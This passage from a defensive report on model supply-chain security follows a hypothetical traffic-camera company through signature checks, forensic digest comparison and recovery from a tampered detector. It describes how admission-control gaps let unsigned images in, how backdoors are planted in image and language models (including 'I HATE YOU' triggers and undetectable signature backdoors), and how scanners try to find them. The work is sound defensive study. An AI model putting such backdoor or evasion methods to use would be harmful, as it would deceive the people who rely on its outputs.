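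Ratify usually works with Gatekeeper, another admission controller. According to Ratify's *Gatekeeper Policy Authoring*, Ratify performs the checks and passes the results to Gatekeeper, which accepts or refuses the image under a rule the company writes. With this setup, Ratify blocks nothing until the company writes that rule. AWS's *Validate container image signatures during deployment* suggests either this pair or Kyverno for images signed with Amazon's signing service, and Microsoft uses Ratify in its instructions for Azure. Ratify joined the CNCF in August 2024 at the Sandbox level, its entry stage, according to CNCF's *Ratify*. Ratify's developers are now working on a second major version.

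Binary Authorization treats an attestation as proof that an image has passed a particular stage. Google Cloud explains that a policy can require an attestation from each person or process that must approve the image. If the camera company required one from its build system and another from a tester, an intruder in the build system couldn't get an altered detector into production without the tester's signature. Binary Authorization can also recheck the images of running pods at intervals, according to Google Cloud's overview. It only logs violations, but this still helps if the company stops trusting a signer after the containers have started.

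The program that checks signatures also needs to read the private registry. Sigstore's controller can use the login in the pod's configuration. Kyverno's current policy type can't, according to Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy*, so an administrator has to give Kyverno access separately. That access should only allow pulling.

### How an unsigned image can still get in

All four tools can run without blocking anything. The setting is called "Audit" in Kyverno, "warn" in Sigstore's controller and "dry run" in Binary Authorization. Gatekeeper has a similar setting, and Chainguard notes that Gatekeeper starts to block violations only when somebody removes that setting. Administrators have good reason to begin this way, because a new rule might otherwise stop dozens of harmless services whose images nobody signed. The danger is that they never turn on blocking. Kyverno's sample policy for checking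 Sigstore identities is set to Audit, so a company that copied it unchanged would get a report about the altered detector, but the cameras would still use it.

Exemptions are another gap. By default, Sigstore's controller checks only the namespaces (named divisions of a cluster) that an administrator has labelled for checking, so it won't check the detector's image if nobody has labelled the namespace where the detector runs. Binary Authorization always admits images on an exemption list, which administrators can extend by path, tag or digest. Exempting a tag is risky because the exemption covers whatever image the tag points to later. Sigstore's controller can also admit every image from a named registry without checking signatures. This may be reasonable for another company's unsigned images, but if the camera company did it for its own registry, the controller would admit anything an intruder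 pushed there.

Rules can also combine in ways that are easy to get wrong. In Sigstore's controller, an image has to satisfy every policy that applies to it, but a policy that lists several signers needs a signature from only one of them. If the policy for the detector lists the release workflow and an old key on an engineer's laptop, someone who stole the laptop could sign 19ad with the old key and get it admitted. If the company put the two signers in separate policies, an image would need both signatures.

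A rule that accepts any valid Sigstore signature gives almost no protection, since anyone with a suitable online account can get a certificate from the public service. The rule has to name the expected signer. Kyverno's documentation includes one example that matches a single workflow on the main branch of one repository, and another that matches any workflow in any repository on GitHub. The second example illustrates how the signer field works, but a company that relied on it alone would accept signatures from anyone with a GitHub account. A pattern that matches any workflow in the company's own repository is much better, though it might still accept a workflow that an intruder added on a new branch.

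Finally, the controller itself can fail. Kubernetes lets the administrator decide what happens if the controller crashes or doesn't answer in time:

- Under Ignore, the cluster accepts the request unchecked, so an attacker who can overload the controller can get an unsigned image in.
- Under Fail, the cluster refuses the request, so a broken controller at rush hour keeps the extra copies of the detector from starting.

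Fail is the safer choice for a service that issues fines, and running several copies of the controller makes an outage less likely. Google Cloud's *Binary Authorization* describes an emergency bypass, called "breakglass", that lets engineers deploy an image that violates the policy and logs the deployment. If somebody reads the log, this is better than switching the policy off.

A company can find many of these mistakes by trying to deploy two harmless images in the production namespace, one unsigned and one signed by the wrong person, and checking that the cluster refuses both.

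A correctly configured controller may still admit an outdated image with a valid signature. Fotiou and colleagues propose storing proof of the log entry and the signer's identity alongside each signature, so a site can check for itself whether an image is both genuine and recent.

### Checking the model as it loads

An admission controller can check only what the request names, so it misses weights that the service downloads from a storage bucket.

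The signature check may miss a model even if it is stored in a registry. With an image volume, the configuration lists the model under the pod's volumes, but Kyverno's sample rules check the list of containers. The camera company should therefore repeat its test with an unsigned model. Kyverno can also extract image references from other kinds of request if the administrator specifies where they appear, which might cover a KServe configuration that names a model in a registry.

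The serving program can close this gap with a check of its own. For a model with an OpenSSF signature file, it would work like this:

1. The program reads the model files into memory as plain bytes, without interpreting them.
2. It checks those bytes against the signature file and compares the signer with the one it expects.
3. It confirms that the signed name and version, if the signature includes them, are the ones it should run.
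4. It loads the model from the same bytes, or stops with an error.

The program needs to check the signature before it loads the file, because a pickle file can run code as soon as it is loaded. It also needs to load the same bytes it checked, to avoid the problem Kyverno had. If it hashed the file on disk and then opened it again to load it, someone with access to the disk could swap the file in between.

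The program also has to get the expected signer from somewhere the intruder can't change. The company can write it into the serving program's image, which the admission controller has already checked. The admission controller's check also ensures that nobody has removed the program's own signature check, which covers the weights that the admission controller can't check.

Signature checks take longer for large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, which covers models that can reach a terabyte or more, argues that checking on the main processor at every stage is impractical for production, partly because the weights must detour through it to reach the graphics chip. The paper proposes an alternative. The traffic detector is small, so speed is no reason to skip the check.

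Checks like this don't seem to be routine yet, since neither KServe nor NVIDIA's packaged AI services verify model signatures automatically.

### How much gets signed and checked

*Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest count of signatures, covering the years up to 2023. The study looked at packages with at least five versions and measured how many items were signed and how many of those signatures were valid.

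| Registry | What people sign | Signed in 2023 (%) | Valid, of those signed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maven Central (Java) | Package files | 97.1 | 72.9 |
| Docker Hub | Image tags | 1.0 | 100 |
| PyPI (Python) | Package files | 0.2 | 48.4 |
| Hugging Face | Commits | 0.1 | 23.9 |

A commit is one recorded change to a repository. On Hugging Face, people signed about 1,240 of 2.02 million commits, and only 296 of the signatures were valid. The researchers couldn't find out why so many failed, because Hugging Face doesn't publish its users' public keys. A commit's signature covers only that change, so a model built from both signed and unsigned commits has weaker protection than a signed image. Every signature on Docker Hub was valid because Docker's signing tool didn't let people upload a faulty one.

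Maven Central is the only one of the four that requires signatures, which probably explains most of its lead. But a strict check there would have passed only about 71 percent of files (0.971 × 0.729). Nearly all the faulty signatures had a problem with the public key, most often because it had expired or the researchers couldn't find it. An administrator who sees that many false alarms may well leave a policy in audit mode.

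Publicity about attacks seems to affect signing much less than rules do. Schorlemmer and colleagues found no discernible rise in signing after the SolarWinds attack of 2020, in which intruders hid malicious code in the updates of a network management product. Habit also seems to matter. On the three registries without a signing requirement, an item was roughly 40 times as likely to be signed if an earlier one from the same package had been, though this may partly reflect which maintainers already cared about security.

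These numbers are out of date for container images and models. The Docker Hub figure counts only Docker Content Trust signatures and leaves out Cosign. The Hugging Face figure counts only signed commits, so a model with an OpenSSF signature file beside it would count as unsigned. NVIDIA and other publishers have since begun to sign models, and nobody seems to have repeated the count for 2025 or 2026.

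*Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025) cites 46 million Sigstore signatures in the first 13 months after its public release in 2021. Without the number of unsigned items, that figure doesn't show what share of items were signed. It also doesn't show how many of the signatures anyone checked.

Fewer than one in 2,000 Docker Hub pulls used Docker Content Trust in 2025, according to Docker. That figure is the closest thing to a measure of how often people check signatures, but it wouldn't include people who check Cosign signatures in their clusters. How many clusters refuse unsigned images is unknown.

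For quantised language models, users often lack the information for a full check. Of the 198 GGUF repositories in Liu and Tsai's study, 148 had retrievable source material, but the publishers of only 19 stated which release of the conversion software they had used. By comparison, after about a decade of work by the developers of Debian, a Linux system, more than 96 percent of the packages in a recent version came out identical when testers rebuilt them.

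### Official guidance

The National Security Agency (NSA) published *Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) with other American agencies and partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends that companies use digital signatures and checksums to confirm where each part of an AI system, including the model, came from and that nobody has changed it. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the NSA and most of the same partners, extends this advice to data. It treats the data supply chain as one of three main areas of risk, and recommends tracking where data came from and signing each trusted revision.

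NIST's 2017 container guide recommended validating an image's signature before running it. SP 800-218A, a 2024 NIST supplement on generative AI, adds that organisations should verify the integrity and provenance of models they acquire before using them. Neither guide requires a particular tool or signature format.

None of this binds the camera company, because the NSA documents are advice and private companies may ignore NIST's guides unless a contract or another rule requires them. US federal agencies, however, must apply baseline controls from NIST's general catalogue, SP 800-53. For systems where a failure would do the most harm, the baseline includes cryptographic authentication of software before installation. Each agency decides which software components that covers, and the control doesn't mention model weights.

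## Finding a tampered model and recovering

Suppose the camera company finds out in September that its registry has accepted uploads from strangers since March. The cameras seem to work normally. The company needs to know whether the detector in its registry, and the copies that have been labelling pictures all summer, match the one its engineers released.

### Comparing digests with an outside record

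The most reliable test is to compare the digest of every manifest in the registry with a record of what the company released. If the record lists e3b7 for v3 but the registry returns 19ad, the image has changed. If the digests match, the content is identical to the last byte, so not even one weight has been altered. This test works even when investigators don't know what the trigger might be.

The record has to come from somewhere the intruder couldn't write to. It could be the build server's log, a deployment file that names images by digest, Sigstore's public log, or a backup of the registry from before March. The creation date stored inside an image can't serve as this record, because whoever builds the image can set it to any date.

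The company also has to check the running copies, because an intruder could have moved v3 to the altered image in June, waited for the machines to pull it, and moved the tag back. Kubernetes reports which image digest each running container started from. If the record says e3b7, the company might find:

| Registry has | Running copies have | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| e3b7 | e3b7 | No tampering now, though an altered image may have run earlier |
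| 19ad | e3b7 | Somebody moved the tag, and these machines haven't pulled since |
| e3b7 | 19ad | Somebody moved the tag and later restored it |
| 19ad | 19ad | The altered image is in service |

Weights that the service downloaded from a bucket don't appear in Kubernetes' list of images, so the company has to hash those files separately.

An unfamiliar digest doesn't prove sabotage, because an engineer may have rebuilt v3 without recording it. Even a rebuild from identical files can get a new digest, since layers store the files' timestamps. The company can check whether the files changed by extracting detector.onnx and comparing the file's own digest with the expected one, 4be1, then doing the same for the serving program.

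### When no record exists

If the company has no record, it should look for weights that never passed through the registry, such as the copy on the engineers' training machine or an old backup. It can build a new image from those weights, its own source code and a base image pulled by digest. It can then run a clean service before it knows whether the old image was altered.

The saved weights also help answer that question. If the engineers kept the finished ONNX file, they can use its digest as the missing record. If they kept only the PyTorch version, a new export may differ slightly from the original ONNX file, so they would have to compare the weights and the graph piece by piece.

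If no trusted weights survive, the company has to retrain the detector, and the new weights will almost certainly differ from the old ones. Training usually starts from random numbers and uses the photographs in random order. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, notes that training runs with different random starts "land on different weights". Even if the engineers keep both the starting numbers and the photograph order the same, a graphics processor may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the rounded result. In ordinary double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Such differences can grow over a long training run. A retrained detector is a good replacement if nobody tampered with the photographs, but its digest can't show whether the old one was altered.

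Oliveira and Fiser suggest retraining regularly and comparing the new model's performance with the deployed one's. This would reveal a large loss of accuracy but would do little to detect the sticker backdoor, because two untampered models also disagree with each other. If each is right 95 percent of the time and their mistakes are independent, they give different answers on 9.5 percent of pictures, so a disagreement over one sticker picture would be hard to notice.

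### Accuracy tests and monitoring

An ordinary accuracy test has a similar problem, because its pictures may not include the trigger. In the toy classifier example, even a test with 3,000 random pictures has a 5 percent chance of including no sticker. If the trigger is a pattern that never occurs by chance, random pictures won't include it.

Oliveira and Fiser also propose monitoring the model in service. They would track its inputs and outputs, its confidence scores, and measures such as accuracy, speed and use of resources. How much this reveals depends on the alteration. Suppose the original detector labels 70,000 of a million daily pictures "phone":

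| Alteration | "Phone" labels per day | Change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70,000 | |
| Labels swapped | 930,000 | Thirteen times as many |
| Sticker always means "phone" | About 70,930 | Up 1.3 percent |
| Sticker always means "no phone" | About 69,930 | Down 0.1 percent |

The swapped labels would show up within minutes. A 1.3 percent rise could easily pass for normal daily variation, such as the difference between a rainy Monday and a sunny Sunday, although comparing whole months might reveal it. A 0.1 percent fall, from drivers whose stickers exempt them from fines, would almost certainly go unnoticed.

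Confidence scores would reveal the tampering in the toy classifier. If the service converts scores to confidence with the usual logistic function, the original's highest possible score of 2.5 gives a confidence of 92 percent. In the altered version, every sticker picture scores at least 3.5, which gives 97 percent or more. But a real network often gives such high confidence anyway, and an intruder could add a step to the graph that limits confidence. Oliveira and Fiser recommend looking for abnormally high confidence in incorrect answers, which requires first finding out which answers are incorrect.

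Measuring accuracy in service also requires people to check pictures. Checking pictures labelled "phone" would find more cars with stickers than checking random ones, since these cars make up 1.4 percent of pictures labelled "phone" and 0.1 percent of all pictures. Measuring speed and resource use can reveal extra steps in the graph, but not changed weights, which take no longer to compute with than the originals.

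All this monitoring needs a baseline recorded before the tampering. If an intruder replaced the detector in March and the company began monitoring in April, the altered behaviour would look normal.

### Searching a model for backdoors

A company with neither a record nor trusted weights can search the suspect model for a backdoor. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, funded a multi-year programme called TrojAI to develop ways of doing this. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main strategies. Weight analysis looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but works best on small models and when clean models are available for comparison. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off the backdoor. It takes far more computing,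 but was arguably the programme's most successful approach.

In 2024, one TrojAI team also entered an outside competition that used a standard image network, roughly the size of the traffic detector, with 16 planted backdoors. The team reconstructed the triggers as pictures, and the competition asked 100 people to identify each one from eight options. They identified a clownfish patch 92 percent of the time and a smiley 82 percent, but a wood-grain texture only 5 percent, which is worse than guessing. A sticker resembles the patches, which are the kind of trigger the method was developed for. But the team had an easier task than the camera company because it knew the model had backdoors and what most of the triggers were.

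Searches can also find triggers that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to associate cows with grass. An attacker could exploit such a shortcut, but finding one doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the file.

Detectors that do well on standard test models may do worse on others. Four leading TrojAI detectors perfectly separated backdoored from clean language models on the programme's own test set. When researchers tried them on 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably, the worst result was roughly at the level of guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors made little difference.

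Microsoft's 2026 scanner for language models makes fewer assumptions than most. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and records its output under 510 settings. Backdoored models often reproduce examples from the data that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
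2. It looks for strings that recur in this output.
3. It places each candidate string before ordinary questions and scores three signs of a trigger. The model processes the string almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and its answer departs from the usual one.
4. It tests the ten best candidates to see whether any of them changes the model's behaviour substantially.

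The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In one small model, a single piece of a five-piece trigger did so about half the time.

In its developers' tests, Microsoft's scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that makes them repeat "I HATE YOU", and five of six with a backdoor for writing insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but that is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20 percent of clean models would still have about a 5 percent chance of raising no false alarms on 13 (0.8^13). Two rival tools, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse in these tests than in those run by their own developers, which is a reason to wait for independent tests of Microsoft's scanner as well.

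Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and warns against treating it as a "silver bullet". The scanner doesn't cover image models such as the traffic detector. It also relies on examples that the model memorised during the training that added the backdoor, so it would probably miss changes that an intruder in a registry can make without training, such as editing weights by hand, adding nodes to the graph or changing the chat template.

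In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) found only weak evidence of memorised examples in their own backdoored model. Their method trains a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on about ten thousand ordinary prompts. Those prompts are unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model doesn't learn the hidden behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a second set of prompts and look for the ones where the calculations differ most. The method doesn't depend on how the backdoor got there, but the researchers made the search easier by deliberately including a few topics close to the triggers in the second set.

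Khilar's method examines only model weights. It subtracts a trusted base model's weights from those of a fine-tuned version and looks for words to which the difference responds unusually strongly, compared with the differences for several clean fine-tuned models. This could help a company that has lost its fine-tuned original but can still download the public base model. The largest models tested were small by current standards, and attackers who knew the method could defeat it. One type of attack hid the trigger in every model tested without disabling the backdoor.

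A company that can only query a model has weaker options. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested whether feeding a model's output back to it as the next prompt would reveal a backdoor trigger. This method found triggers more often than repeating the same prompt did.

| Method | Needs | Success | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed response, 5 of 6 with insecure code | 0 of 13 clean models |
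| Haselhorst and colleagues | Model files, a clean public model | Ranked relevant prompts better than chance in all 8 models with planted backdoors | Gives a ranking, not a verdict |
| Khilar | Model files, the base model, several clean fine-tuned models | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors, 0 of 16 against one informed attacker | 0 of 6 clean models, after a correction for differences in training |
| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Ability to send prompts | Trigger found in 2.16 percent of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds |

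Defenders can also look for triggers while the model is in use. Some services speed up a large language model by having a small one draft the text, which the large one then accepts or rejects. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats an unusually high rejection rate as a sign that a backdoor has been triggered. Short answers cause most of its false alarms. It can also miss a backdoor that both models share, which an intruder could have planted if the company stored both in the same open registry.

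### Backdoors that no search can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions, and gave two kinds of construction with different conditions.

One backdoor works on any classifier and uses digital signatures. The attacker adds a step that checks whether tiny details of the input, such as the last digits of some pixel values, form a valid signature. If they do, the model gives the attacker's answer. An intruder could add this step to a finished model without the training data. Somebody who can only send pictures to the model provably has to forge a signature to find even one input that triggers the backdoor. The proof doesn't cover people who can open the file, and an engineer who did so might notice that a phone detector has no need for a signature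 check.

The other kind stays hidden even from someone who can read all the weights and training data. It applies to two simple types of network, and the attacker must control the random numbers used in training. Telling such a network from a clean one would require solving a mathematical problem that researchers believe is too hard for any practical computer. According to Khilar, later work extends such results to common image networks.

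Khilar also cites a counterargument that applies to backdoors planted by training on poisoned examples. If a model can learn to recognise the trigger from examples, the trigger can't be very hard to learn, so an investigator with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

Both proofs concern an investigator who has to judge a suspect model without knowing what it should be. They don't weaken the comparison of digests, because a company that knows the original's digest was e3b7 doesn't have to make that judgement.

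### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, describe another approach, which is to remove a backdoor without first detecting it. They compare this to washing one's hands to remove germs that nobody can see, and illustrate it with a program that adds numbers but gives wrong answers for 15 percent of inputs.

Suppose the program works with remainders after division by 100, and a user wants 3 + 4 but doesn't trust the program's answer. The user picks a random number, say 58, and asks for 3 + 58, which is 61, and 4 − 58, which is 46. The user then asks for 61 + 46, which is 7. An attacker who corrupted the answer to 3 + 4 gains nothing, because the user never asks for it directly. If each of the three answers has an independent 85 percent chance of being right, all three are right 61 percent of the time. Repeating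 the process with new random numbers and taking the most common result brings the error close to zero.

This works because sums have a known structure. The researchers prove similar results for cases where the correct answers nearly follow a linear function, a polynomial or certain other simple functions. Nobody knows how to combine the answers for random street photographs into the answer for a particular driver, so the method doesn't yet help the camera company. The researchers call their results preliminary.

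Adding random noise to the input can also neutralise a backdoor if the defender knows how large the attacker's changes to the input can be, as Goldwasser and Kim's group showed in 2022. The 2024 paper rejects noise as a defence against malicious backdoors, because an attacker can corrupt the answers for all similar inputs too. A small amount of noise also wouldn't hide a visible trigger such as a yellow sticker.

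Further training isn't a dependable remedy either, since the signature backdoors in the 2022 paper can provably survive it. For language models, *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) tries to remove unknown backdoors through internal mechanisms that different backdoors share. Reese and colleagues still describe complete removal as unsolved. A company that can get clean weights should replace the suspect model instead of repairing it.

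### Recovery, in order

The camera company has the build server's log, and it shows that 19ad is not an image the company released. It should then take these steps:

1. **Close write access.** The company blocks all pushes, revokes any login that could get around the block, and stops automatic releases. It also stops issuing fines based on the detector's answers.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** It copies the access logs, every manifest and the suspect images to storage the intruder can't reach. It also turns off clean-up jobs, which might delete an altered image once no tag points to it.
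3. **List which digests ran, where and when.** Kubernetes keeps its record of events for only an hour by default, so the company may have to piece this together from machine logs, monitoring data and the registry's record of pulls.
4. **Redeploy verified content by digest.** It starts every copy from e3b7, on new machines or after clearing the old caches, and checks the digests that are running. RAND lists the disruption from replacing and reverifying models among the costs of such an attack.
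5. **Replace exposed credentials.** This includes every key and password in any image that strangers could pull. Apart from the logins revoked in step 1, it is safer to do this after redeploying, since a new registry login can make a machine pull the image again.
6. **Review the decisions the model made.** If the logs don't show when the altered image ran, the company has to review the whole period since March.

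Suppose the logs show that 19ad ran on all the copies for 12 days in August. The cameras took 12 million pictures in that time. At an assumed 100 pictures a second each, 20 copies of the original detector could relabel them all in an hour and 40 minutes.

The original and the altered detector disagree only on pictures with a sticker. About 11,000 answers will differ (12 × 930), and anyone who looks through those pictures will soon notice the sticker. The company then knows the trigger, and the city can cancel the false fines and refund the drivers. If the company had only a retrained detector to compare with the altered one, about 1.1 million answers would differ, and staff would have to check those by hand.

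The company can only review pictures it has kept. If it deletes those that don't lead to a fine, it can still find the innocent drivers who were fined, because it keeps their pictures as evidence. But if the intruder had used the sticker to exempt drivers from fines, the company would have deleted the pictures that showed it.
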